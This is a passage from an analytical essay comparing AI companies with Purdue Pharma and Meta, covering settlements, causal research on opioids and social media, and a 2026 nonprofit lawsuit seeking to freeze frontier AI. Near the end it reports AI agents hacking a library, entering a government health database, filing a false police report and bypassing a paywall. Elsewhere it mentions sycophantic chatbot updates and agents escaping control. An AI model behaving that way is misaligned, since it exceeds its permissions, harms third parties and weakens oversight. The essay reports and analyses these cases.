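Thirteen years later Purdue Pharma itself pleaded guilty to three felonies. The first was a conspiracy to defraud the United States and break the drug laws. Purdue had told the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which polices controlled drugs, that it ran an effective programme against diversion, while it kept marketing opioids to more than 100 doctors and other prescribers whom it had good reason to suspect of diverting them. The other two were conspiracies to pay kickbacks, one to doctors and one to a medical software company whose program prompted doctors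 to consider opioids like Purdue's. These crimes took place largely after the 2007 plea, so the first punishment did not reform the company.

A federal judge sentenced Purdue on 28 April 2026 to $5.5 billion in fines and penalties. Under the plea deal, the government will collect only $225 million of that sum if the rest of Purdue's assets go to its creditors, according to KTVU's *$5.5B judgment against Purdue Pharma paves way for opioid deal* (2026). Purdue had filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and in 2024 the US Supreme Court rejected an earlier plan that would have shielded its owners, the Sackler family, from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to the plan. Judge Sean Lane approved a revised plan in November 2025. It took effect on 1 May 2026, according to *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring* by Davis Polk, the law firm that represented Purdue.

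The settlement is worth $7.4 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal* reports that the Sacklers are to pay about $6.5 billion of it over 15 years, and that about $850 million of the total will go to individuals and families. Purdue no longer exists, and its successor, Knoa Pharma, will make medicines for addiction and overdose. Disputes over collecting the money continue. *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas* (Colliander, 2026) reports that on 28 October Lane refused to halt the sale of a Connecticut mansion belonging to Richard Sackler, a former head of Purdue, and his wife.

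The family is making its payments under a settlement in which it did not admit wrongdoing. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform (2020) published internal documents that, according to its chairwoman, show that Sackler "recklessly pushed" executives to flood the market even after the 2007 settlement. The family denies wrongdoing, and no court has ruled on the accusation.

### The states with triplicate forms

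None of this shows how many deaths OxyContin caused. Other possible causes of the rise in overdose deaths include economic decline and new guidelines that urged doctors to treat pain more aggressively. A lawyer for Purdue blamed careless doctors and drug dealers. Purdue had launched OxyContin nationwide at once, so researchers had no obvious comparison group of Americans without it.

In *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (2021), Alpert, Evans and colleagues identified a comparison group from Purdue's own files, which they got through public records requests to states that had investigated or sued the company. In 1996, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to prescribe the most tightly controlled drugs on a special triplicate form, with one copy going to the state. Doctors disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny. Before OxyContin's launch, Purdue's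 researchers found that doctors in such states would hardly ever prescribe it, and recommended promoting it only elsewhere.

The five states had adopted the rule between 1939 and 1982, before OxyContin existed. This is close to an experiment, because an old administrative rule determined how much of the drug and its marketing each state received. Alpert and colleagues compared how overdose deaths changed in the two groups of states, a method called difference-in-differences. If deaths per 100,000 people rise by six in one group and by two in the other, the estimated effect of the launch is the extra four. The method assumes that death rates in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and their trends had been similar before 1996.

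By 2000, states without triplicate forms were receiving more than two and a half times as much OxyContin per person as states with them. Their overdose death rates had started lower than those in the triplicate states but rose above them within a few years.

| Period | Extra overdose deaths a year per 100,000 people in states without triplicate forms | Increase over the estimated rate with the forms |
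|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

Alpert and colleagues estimate that if these states had required the forms when OxyContin arrived, they would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths and 45% fewer opioid overdose deaths over the whole period.

The researchers then tested other explanations. Doctors in the triplicate states do not seem to have been warier of painkillers in general, since they prescribed hydrocodone, a similar opioid that the rule mostly did not cover, at nearly the same rate as doctors elsewhere. It also seems unlikely that the forms had created a lasting culture of caution, because Indiana and Michigan dropped theirs in 1994 and their overdose deaths rose just as they did in states that had never had the forms. The gap remained in comparisons with the other large states. The researchers also tried every group of five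 states without the forms, and none had growth in overdose deaths as low as the triplicate states.

This is causal evidence of a kind nobody has for chatbots, but it has limits. Alpert and colleagues had no state-by-state record of Purdue's marketing at the launch. They inferred it from the company's plans and from payments to doctors in 2013–2016, which were 44% to 71% higher per person in the states without the forms. Their estimate that OxyContin explains 79% of the national rise in overdose deaths since 1996 is an extrapolation and deserves less trust. They didn't measure how much pain the drug relieved. They also couldn't separate the effect of Purdue's false claims from that of its ordinary advertising, so the study shows that the launch killed people but not how many would have lived if the salespeople had been honest.

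A similar study of chatbots would need places or groups that got the product later, or with different safeguards. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, too short a period to show much about mental health. Companies could create better comparisons by introducing new safeguards in some places before others and letting outside researchers see the results.

### The duty to report suspicious orders

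Purdue's drugs reached patients through wholesale distributors and pharmacies, which US law required to watch for diversion. Since the 1970s, federal rules have required distributors to run a system to detect suspicious orders, such as unusually large or frequent ones, and to report them to the DEA. Pharmacists must refuse to fill a prescription they know has no legitimate medical purpose. Manufacturers and distributors also report their deliveries of the most tightly controlled drugs to the government, and Alpert and colleagues used these records to measure where OxyContin went.

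The system often failed when somebody had to act on a warning. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit upheld the DEA's decision to stop a distributor called Masters Pharmaceutical from handling controlled drugs. A computer program at Masters held unusual orders for review, but employees often shipped, reduced or deleted them without reporting them. Reporting an order meant risking the loss of a customer. The DEA had the delivery records all along but was also slow to act, as the Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2019.

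Courts have treated these companies inconsistently. The three largest distributors agreed in 2022 to pay up to $21 billion, without admitting fault. In Ohio a jury found the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart liable in 2021, and a judge ordered them to pay two counties about $650 million. In 2024 the state's supreme court decided that Ohio law did not allow that kind of claim, without ruling on the pharmacies' conduct.

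### Applying the test

| Feature | OxyContin | AI companies | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers' own records can reveal misuse | Orders and prescriptions | Conversations and account activity | Match |
| Sellers must report suspected misuse | Yes, for every suspicious order | Laws cover only some serious incidents | Partial match |
| Sales claims contradicted internal evidence | Purdue admitted it | States allege it about ChatGPT | Unknown |
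| Causal evidence of injury | Strong | Little so far | Unknown |
| Known biological mechanism | Yes | None comparable | Mismatch |
| A regulator approved the product before sale | Yes | US law requires no such approval | Mismatch |
| A professional stood between seller and user | A doctor prescribed it | Most people use chatbots directly | Mismatch |
| The product met a real need | Pain relief | Many kinds of work | Match |

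The comparison is most useful for monitoring. A company that runs its models on its own computers can look for signs of fraud or hacking, much as a distributor can look for a small-town pharmacy ordering far too many pills. The AI company can see more than the distributor could, because a request may reveal what the user wants. An AI company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't see how people use it.

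The Masters case is a reason to ask AI companies what their staff do with alerts, as well as whether they have a monitoring system. AI companies probably have a weaker commercial incentive to ignore alerts. Purdue aimed its sales visits at the doctors who prescribed the most opioids, some of whom were the most likely to be diverting them, whereas most of Anthropic's revenue comes from ordinary businesses. Going by the 2020 plea, a critic alleging concealment would need to show that a company vouched for its monitoring while it knowingly continued to serve accounts it had good reason to think were dangerous. Records of flagged accounts, and of what employees did next, would settle that, but outsiders do not have them.

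Opioids act on receptors in the brain and can slow breathing until it stops, so a coroner can find the drug in the blood and connect it to the death. A chatbot leaves no trace in the body, so families who blame one for a suicide have to reconstruct its influence from messages and from what else was happening in the person's life.

The lack of a doctor between an AI company and its users could make the company look better or worse than Purdue. Purdue could blame prescribers, while an AI company whose chatbot talks directly to a teenager has nobody comparable to blame. But doctors also made Purdue's deception more effective, because patients trusted their doctors, who trusted the salespeople.

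Grey and Segerie cite drug companies as an industry that seldom races to the bottom on safety, and they credit strict approval, liability and reputation. They may be right about most drugs, but OxyContin passed the approval process because the FDA mainly assessed whether the tablet relieved pain safely when patients swallowed it as directed. It didn't test what happens when people crush the tablets, or when a sales force tells family doctors that addicts dislike them. The FDA changed the label in 2001, more than five years after approval. The change removed the claim about abuse, but Alpert and colleagues note that it also widened the market for long-term use. Anyone who proposes licensing AI models like medicines has to explain who would check uses and sales claims after the licence is granted.

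Fixing the product late was also risky because people needed it. In 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was harder to abuse. Heroin deaths then rose faster in the states where OxyContin misuse had been most common, as people who were already dependent switched to heroin. Deaths from fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, followed as it spread through the heroin supply. A company or regulator that abruptly restricts a chatbot on which some users depend emotionally could likewise push them towards one with fewer safeguards, though nobody has measured how many would switch.

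## Social media and research on users

No medical test can show that social media caused a teenager's problems, so a company accused of harming a teenager can always point to other troubles in that teenager's life. A chatbot maker can do the same. But social media companies know far more about their users than cigarette makers knew about smokers. Meta's staff surveyed teenagers about how its apps made them feel, and in one pilot study people stopped using Facebook so that researchers could see what changed.

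### The Instagram slides

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published findings from internal research that Frances Haugen had copied before she left Facebook (now Meta). A 2019 slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." In March 2020 the company's researchers reported that 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they felt bad about their bodies. Other teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression without being prompted.

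Pratiti Raychoudhury, the company's head of research, answered that the newspaper had picked out the worst results. One survey asked about twelve problems, such as loneliness and anxiety. For eleven of them, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram made it better than said it made it worse. Body image was the exception, though 22% said Instagram helped and nearly half noticed no difference. She added that some of the research drew on only 40 teenagers.

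The 32% figure covers only girls who already had a body image problem, which the 2019 slide left out. A girl who says Instagram made her feel worse is also guessing at the cause, and a survey can't check that. But Meta relied on the same kind of guess for the eleven favourable results.

The slides are better evidence of what people at Meta believed. The *Journal* reported that the findings had gone into a 2020 presentation to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. In March 2021 he told Congress that the research he had seen showed that using social apps to connect with other people could benefit mental health. Some research, including Meta's own, did show this, but he left out the body image results. In August two senators asked Meta for its internal findings on young people, and Meta did not provide them. This is fair evidence that Meta concealed its findings, although the findings themselves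 were weak.

### Project Mercury

An experiment, unlike a survey, can show whether people change when they stop using an app. In November 2025 Reuters reported on a court filing by US school districts suing Meta and other companies. The districts' lawyers alleged that Meta had started such an experiment, called Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves less with others. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result.

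The lawyers quoted an employee who wrote that the study did show a "causal impact on social comparison". Another employee worried that staying quiet would look like what the tobacco companies did when they knew cigarettes were bad and kept the information to themselves. The lawyers also alleged that Meta later told Congress it had no way to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. In his account, the people who felt better were those who already believed that Facebook was bad for them, so the study had measured their expectations. This is a real problem, because participants know whether they have stopped using Facebook, while patients in a drug trial can be given a dummy pill without knowing it. Researchers can reduce the problem, but not remove it, by measuring things that participants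 don't report themselves, such as sleep recorded by a watch.

Stopping a flawed pilot looks innocent if the company then runs a better study, and Meta partly did. In autumn 2020 it worked with outside academics on a much larger experiment in which people left Facebook or Instagram, and the academics published the results in 2025. But that experiment focused on the US election and included only adults. The charge that Meta buried Project Mercury therefore depends on what its managers wrote when they cancelled it. So far the public has mostly seen messages selected by the plaintiffs' lawyers.

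### What the juries saw

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in December 2023, after an undercover investigation into child sex trafficking on Facebook and Instagram. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the trial in *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026). The state used internal messages to argue that Meta had repeatedly ignored warnings. Jurors also heard that Meta had encrypted chats by default although staff had warned that this would make predators harder to investigate. On 24 March 2026, after less than a day of deliberation, the jury found that Meta had misled consumers about safety. It counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. The verdict is good evidence that Meta deceived consumers about predators, but it doesn't show that scrolling makes teenagers depressed.

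A Los Angeles jury took up that question in a suit by a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven. Section 230 shields platforms from liability for users' posts, so her lawyers based the case on the apps' design, including endless feeds, autoplaying videos and filters that alter faces. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), jurors saw a Meta document stating that to win teenagers "we must bring them in as tweens". Another memo described 11-year-olds as four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, though Meta's minimum age is 13.

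These two documents show that Meta wanted young children as users and knew it had them. They don't show that anyone thought the children were being injured, although Kaley's lawyer told jurors that other files did. Zuckerberg testified that safety had always been a priority, and asked why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. Smokers are a counterexample, and the jury had to decide whether Instagram users resembled them. Meta and Google also pointed to records of abuse at Kaley's home and said her therapist had never listed social media as a cause.

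On 25 March, after nine days of deliberation, the jury found both companies negligent. The jurors were not unanimous, but California requires only nine of twelve to agree in a civil case. They awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation, with Meta to pay 70%. They also found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression and fraud, and added $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snapchat had settled with her before the trial.

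In August the New Mexico judge ruled on the second half of the state's case, whether Meta had created a public nuisance. The judge went further than either jury by finding that the design of Facebook and Instagram had contributed to higher rates of depression, self-harm and suicide risk among the state's young people. Meta must pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*, 2026). The judge also compared the company to a polluter and ordered tighter controls on children's accounts (Maruf, *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567 million*, 2026).

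New Mexico won a far larger judgment of $25 billion in October, but that case was about privacy and content moderation on Facebook (Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026)). The $25 billion was not a penalty for harming teenagers, which was the subject of a separate case.

None of these findings is final. In June, the Los Angeles trial judge refused to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). Meta has also promised to appeal the New Mexico verdict and the nuisance ruling.

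A second Los Angeles trial could have tested whether the first jury was unusual, but Meta settled with the plaintiff on 30 October, during jury selection (Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*), and Snap settled three days later (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

### The settlement with the states

On 18 August 2026 Meta went on trial in federal court in Oakland, where California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused it of misrepresenting the risks to teenagers. The states relied heavily on internal research obtained through discovery, according to EPIC, a privacy group. Jurors had heard from two whistleblowers and a psychologist, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had just begun his testimony (Daily Journal) when Meta settled on 26 August. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, so the jury never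 ruled on what the company knew. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day (MLex, *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval*, 2026). Because Meta agreed to the judgment, an appeals court is unlikely to review it.

Meta's settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and is worth up to about $17.1 billion. Roughly $12 billion of that is guaranteed, spread over ten years. The total is about 1% of Meta's market value, according to *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'* (Gioino, 2026). Texas settled separately for $1 billion, New Mexico stayed out, and Florida is still suing and has accused the others of settling for "peanuts".

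Meta must make these changes for users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can change
- no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and no notifications during school hours
- like counts hidden by default, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- a feed that an algorithm has not personalised, for those who choose it

Meta also has a year to start telling children, teenagers and adults apart to a required level of accuracy. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and can report concerns to a committee of attorneys general. But the auditor's recommendations are not binding, and the states apparently have to keep its reports confidential, as Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute pointed out (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). A court order also forbids Meta from making further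 misleading statements about its safety features (OPB, *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*, 2026).

Meta owes the remaining $5 billion only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap, which were not part of the case, accept equivalent limits and make comparable payments. If they do, Meta will also cut the daily limit to one hour.

Daphne Keller, who studies the regulation of online platforms, could find no precedent for a company paying state officials "a bounty to impose specific rules on its competitors". Keller (2026) calculates in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* that each attorney general gets about $235 million on average now and could eventually get $333 million. An attorney general deciding how to deal with TikTok could therefore receive almost $100 million more if Meta's rivals accept Meta's terms, even if other terms would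 protect children better. TikTok made a similar arrangement a month later. It will pay Alabama $116.2 million, and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it.

Keller's other objection is that users, including children, had no chance to challenge rules that a legislature might not be allowed to pass. The lawyer Jeff Kosseff gives an example in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal* (2026). A federal appeals court has blocked a California law on like counts because it probably violated free speech, yet the settlement hides the counts by default. Meta agreed to that, but Kosseff doubts it had much choice, because it had warned that losing the litigation could cost it $1.4 trillion.

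Meta's defence is that teenagers move between dozens of apps, so a limit on one may only send them to another. That is a good reason for common rules, but the states don't need to profit from them. The clause also protects Meta commercially, because a company that limits teenagers' time when its rivals don't will lose some of them. The 1998 tobacco settlement dealt with the same worry differently, by reducing the signatories' payments if they lost market share to companies that had not signed.

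### Whether this was a "Big Tobacco moment"

Many commentators called Meta's settlement social media's "Big Tobacco moment". Juvaria Shahid disagrees in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (2026). She works for Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs against OpenAI, so she has an interest in tougher outcomes.

Her first reason is that the products differ. A cigarette is the same for everyone, whereas Meta's algorithms keep changing and use what the company has learned about each user to hold their attention and sell advertising. The 1998 agreement could restrict billboards and sports sponsorship, but a restriction on Meta has to apply to the product itself.

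The second is that the new limits do not go far enough. Teenagers get the personalised feed and autoplay unless they or their parents change the settings, and most people keep the defaults. Mosseri testified that Instagram had struggled to get teenagers to use its "Take a Break" feature. Meta can still collect data and show targeted adverts during the two permitted hours. Shahid quotes Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer who testified in Oakland, comparing the time limit to allowing children two hours of cigarettes a day.

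Béjar's statement assumes that Instagram, like tobacco, has no safe dose. The evidence doesn't support that, since many studies find that teenagers who use social media lightly do about as well as those who don't use it. Shahid's criticism of the default settings is stronger, because Meta accepted protective defaults for like counts and overnight access, and she sees no reason to treat the feed differently.

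The tobacco companies also had to publish their files. Meta's auditor will see comparable material, but the public probably won't, and that is a bigger difference than the money.

### How much social media harms teenagers

Researchers mostly agree that teenagers who use social media heavily are, on average, somewhat more depressed than others. They disagree about how strong the link is and how much of it exists because social media causes depression.

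In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 355,000 teenagers in the United States and the United Kingdom. They found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Eating potatoes was nearly as strongly linked to lower well-being.

The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt replied that this average mixed television with social media, and boys with girls. For girls and social media alone, they put the correlation at about 0.15 to 0.2. A correlation of that size explains only 2% to 4% of the variation, but the effect can look much larger when researchers compare the heaviest users with light users. In a British study of 14-year-olds by Yvonne Kelly and colleagues, 38% of the girls who spent five or more hours a day on social media had symptoms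 of depression, compared with 12% of light users.

Neither correlation establishes causation. In a 2024 *Nature* review of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, the psychologist Candice Odgers argued that young people who already have mental health problems tend to use social media more. A National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that the research did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescent health across the population.

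Experiments give stronger evidence of causation. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to stay off it for four weeks in 2018, and later ran the 2020 election experiment with Meta. Luca Braghieri and colleagues used the order in which American colleges got access to Facebook from 2004, much as the opioid researchers used the states with triplicate forms. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments by other researchers. All these studies report results in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores are spread.

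| Research | What changed | Average effect on mood or mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 | Four weeks without Facebook | 0.09 better |
| Braghieri and colleagues, 2022 | Facebook arrived at a college | 0.085 worse |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2025 | Six weeks without Facebook | 0.060 better |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2025 | Six weeks without Instagram | 0.041 better |
| Ferguson, 2024 | Less social media, 27 experiments pooled | 0.088 better, but could be zero |

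An improvement of 0.04 to 0.09 would move a person from the middle of a group of 100 past two to four others. In the 2025 experiment, women under 25 seemed to get most of the benefit of leaving Instagram, though the researchers called this finding exploratory.

Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that Ferguson had included experiments lasting a week or less, in which people may feel worse because they miss the app. They found larger benefits in the longer experiments. Short studies can also exaggerate the benefits. In 2025 the psychiatrist John Torous and colleagues reported that symptoms of depression fell by about 25% in young adults who took a week off social media. But the participants had volunteered for the break, and the study had no comparison group that kept using social media as usual.

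Most of these experiments recruited adults, because researchers can't easily pay children to leave an app. They also usually removed one person while that person's friends stayed, which could have made leaving feel lonely. The college study avoided this problem, because Facebook reached whole campuses at once, and found an effect of about the same size. But Facebook in 2005 had no phone app, and it had no feed for most of the study period.

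A small average effect can still matter. Suppose 10% of teenagers score above the threshold at which doctors diagnose depression, and social media raises every teenager's score by 0.1 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 11.9% will now be above the threshold, or about 190,000 more teenagers with depression in a population of ten million. Researchers can therefore honestly describe the same effect as tiny or as a public health problem.

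Age seems to matter too. Orben and colleagues found in British data that heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15, with little sign of this at most other ages. Social media probably does some harm to teenagers on average, and more to some girls, but it explains only part of the rise in depression. These conclusions deserve only moderate confidence because little of the experimental evidence is about teenagers.

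### Malice without a consensus

The Los Angeles jury could find malice while researchers were still arguing because it had different questions to answer. Jurors had to decide whether social media was a "substantial factor" in one woman's illness, not whether it harms teenagers on average. In California, a substantial factor must be more than a remote or trivial cause, but it need not be the main one.

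Suppose an app makes 50 of every 1,000 heavy users worse by a full standard deviation and has no effect on the other 950. The average effect is 0.05 standard deviations, in line with the experiments. If one of the 50 sues and wins, the jury is right, and so is the researcher who calls the average effect small. But jurors have no direct way to tell whether the plaintiff is one of the 50, so they rely on her testimony, her records and expert witnesses. Kaley's history at home could have made her ill by itself, so her case was hard to judge, and a second jury might have decided it differently.

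Malice is a separate question. California defines it to include conscious disregard of other people's safety, but a plaintiff has to prove it with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for negligence. A company can consciously disregard a risk without knowing its size. If its own researchers say that a feature is hurting some children, and managers keep the feature because it increases the time children spend on the platform, jurors may call that malice even if later research finds that the average harm was slight.

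The New Mexico judge's ruling is harder to reconcile with the science because it covers a whole state's young people, and the National Academies found the evidence insufficient at the population level. The judge may have had better evidence, since the National Academies committee did not have access to Meta's files in 2023. Or the court may have gone beyond what the data could support, as public opinion did about silicone implants. The appeal may not settle this, because appeals courts mostly review the law and defer to the trial court on facts.

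The scientific dispute also makes it hard to accuse Meta of a doubt campaign. After the Los Angeles verdict, the company said that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Many independent researchers would accept that statement, whereas Reynolds's claim of an "open controversy" about smoking contradicted settled evidence. The better charge is selective disclosure, in which a company takes part in a public debate but withholds some of the relevant data.

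### Applying the test to chatbots

| Feature | Social media | AI chatbots | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young users | Many, some below the minimum age | Many, and the states dispute the age ratings | Match |
| Data on users' distress | Surveys, usage records, a pilot experiment | Whole conversations | Match |
| Income from attention | Nearly all of it, through advertising | Some companies, but not Anthropic | Partial match |
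| Same companies | Meta and Google | Meta and Google, but not OpenAI or Anthropic | Partial match |
| Unfavourable research held back | Slides that came out through a leak, a cancelled pilot | Nothing proven | Unknown |
| Average harm to users | Probably small, disputed | Little evidence so far | Unknown |
| Who writes what the user reads | Mostly other users | The company's own model | Mismatch |

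Of the five industries, social media is the closest match for present harm. Social media and AI companies can both watch for users' distress as it happens, and outsiders depend on what the companies choose to release. OpenAI has been more open in one respect, since it published its estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, while Meta's comparable figures were leaked.

Some social media companies also develop AI. In August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, removed the passage and said it should never have been there. This evidence differs from the Instagram slides because staff had approved the behaviour in writing, and no study is needed to see that it was wrong. A month later the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies,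 including Meta, Google's parent company and OpenAI, to explain how they test chatbots that act as companions.

The business models of Meta and AI companies are less alike than critics often suggest. Meta earns more when teenagers spend longer on Instagram. A company that sells subscriptions earns the same from a customer who chats for ten minutes as from one who chats all night, and pays more to serve the second. But it still wants customers to renew, and OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026, which brings it closer to Meta. A chatbot can also become too eager to please without adverts. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company had given more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. It admitted that some expert testers had felt the behaviour was slightly off before the release, but it went ahead partly because users in trials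 liked the new version. Meta is likewise accused of letting usage figures outweigh staff concerns, though OpenAI reversed its decision within days and explained why.

Section 230 was an obstacle for Kaley's lawyers because other users had posted most of what she saw. AI companies have a weaker defense here because their own products write the replies. They are also less able to argue, as Meta has done, that nobody can tell which of several apps caused the harm, because transcripts record exactly what the chatbot told the user and when. Transcripts could also help the company if they show the chatbot urging the user to get help.

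Meta's experience may have taught other companies the wrong lesson, which is to avoid asking users whether they are unhappy. Plaintiffs used evidence that Meta's own researchers had produced, and a company that does no such research has none to leak. In September 2025, current and former Meta staff told Congress that after Haugen's disclosures, company lawyers had begun to screen and sometimes block research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta called this a false narrative built from a few examples. An AI company worried about leaks and lawsuits could decide not to study its teenage users, and outsiders would be unable to tell whether it had found no harm or had not looked.

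The social media record offers little evidence about loss of control. The closest parallel is Facebook's ranking software, which optimized for a measurable target, such as comments and shares, and sometimes promoted posts its designers would not have chosen. But the engineers could see the target and change it, and the software did not interfere.

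## Whether public warnings set AI companies apart

In all five earlier cases, companies denied the harm or played it down. Philip Morris did not publicly accept that smoking causes lung cancer until 1999, and Exxon published sound climate science in journals while its advertisements cast doubt on it. Leaders of AI companies, by contrast, have warned the public for years that their industry might cause a catastrophe. In 2014 Elon Musk, who now runs SpaceX, compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". In 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2025 Dario Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI at about one in four.

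Whether these warnings make AI companies different from cigarette companies depends on what the cigarette companies did wrong.

### Silence or carrying on

Amodei's comparison implies that the cigarette and opioid companies did wrong by keeping quiet. If so, a company that warns the public avoids that wrong. Another view is that those companies did wrong by continuing to sell products they knew were killing people, and that their denials mattered mostly because they kept the sales going. On that view, a company that predicts a catastrophe and keeps building has given evidence against itself.

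After 1999 Philip Morris admitted that cigarettes were harmful but kept selling them. Anyone who thinks it was still doing something wrong must hold at least part of the conduct view. In the US, however, the health warnings that cigarette packets have carried since 1966 gave the companies some legal protection. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the federal labelling law stopped smokers from arguing that advertisements after 1969 should have warned them more clearly, though they could still sue for fraud.

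But the conduct view condemns too much if continuing despite a known danger is enough for blame. Surgeons know that some of their patients will die in the operating theatre, and vaccine makers know that a few people will react badly. Their work is acceptable because the benefits are large and the patients have agreed to the risk. A public warning by an AI company doesn't show that the danger outweighs the benefits, or that the people exposed to it had no say.

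### The nonprofits' lawsuit

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The four nonprofits want the court to forbid the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on that date, according to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026). They also want to stop AI systems from running research on more capable AI by themselves.

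The nonprofits take the conduct view and base much of their opening on the companies' warnings. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they quote Altman, Amodei, Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They credit the companies with being frank and add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

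Some of these quotations are weak evidence of knowledge. Musk and Altman were describing fears about a technology nobody had built yet. Amodei's one-in-four estimate covers the whole future of AI, including what other companies and governments do, and "really, really badly" could mean outcomes short of extinction. The nonprofits nevertheless write that the companies assign "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to their own creations causing extreme devastation.

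A better quotation comes from the share prospectus that Anthropic amended two days before the suit. The company warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover it. This matters to everyone else too, because if neither insurers nor the company can pay for the loss, the victims will bear it.

The nonprofits also list incidents that have already happened, as well as forecasts. Besides the Hugging Face breach, they cite cases in which agents tried to hack a university's digital library in New Mexico, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. Press reports attributed the library and health database incidents to OpenAI and the other two to Anthropic. None of these was close to a catastrophe, but a company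 that has had one escape has much less reason to be surprised by another.

How much the warnings help the nonprofits depends on which legal claim the judge takes up. They are suing under California's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful or unfair business practices and generally doesn't require proof of intent. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) gives the five practices they call unlawful:

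- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The nonprofits also call this conduct a public nuisance, and the warnings could matter more for that claim. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a case about lead paint, a California appeals court required proof that the manufacturers had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing of the hazard. The manufacturers disputed that they had known. An AI company whose chief executive has described the danger on television would find it harder to deny knowledge, although the lead paint case concerned a hazard that was already in homes.

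The nonprofits must also show a loss of their own. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of control problems persuasive but thinks the case for a freeze is much harder to make. He objects that the nonprofits treat incomplete understanding of AI models as an inability to control them. Nobody can predict everything an aircraft or a medicine will do, but governments allow both because people can test, limit and monitor them. This is a fair objection to the claim that ignorance alone justifies a ban. The companies still have to show that their testing and monitoring are good enough, and the July breach made that harder.

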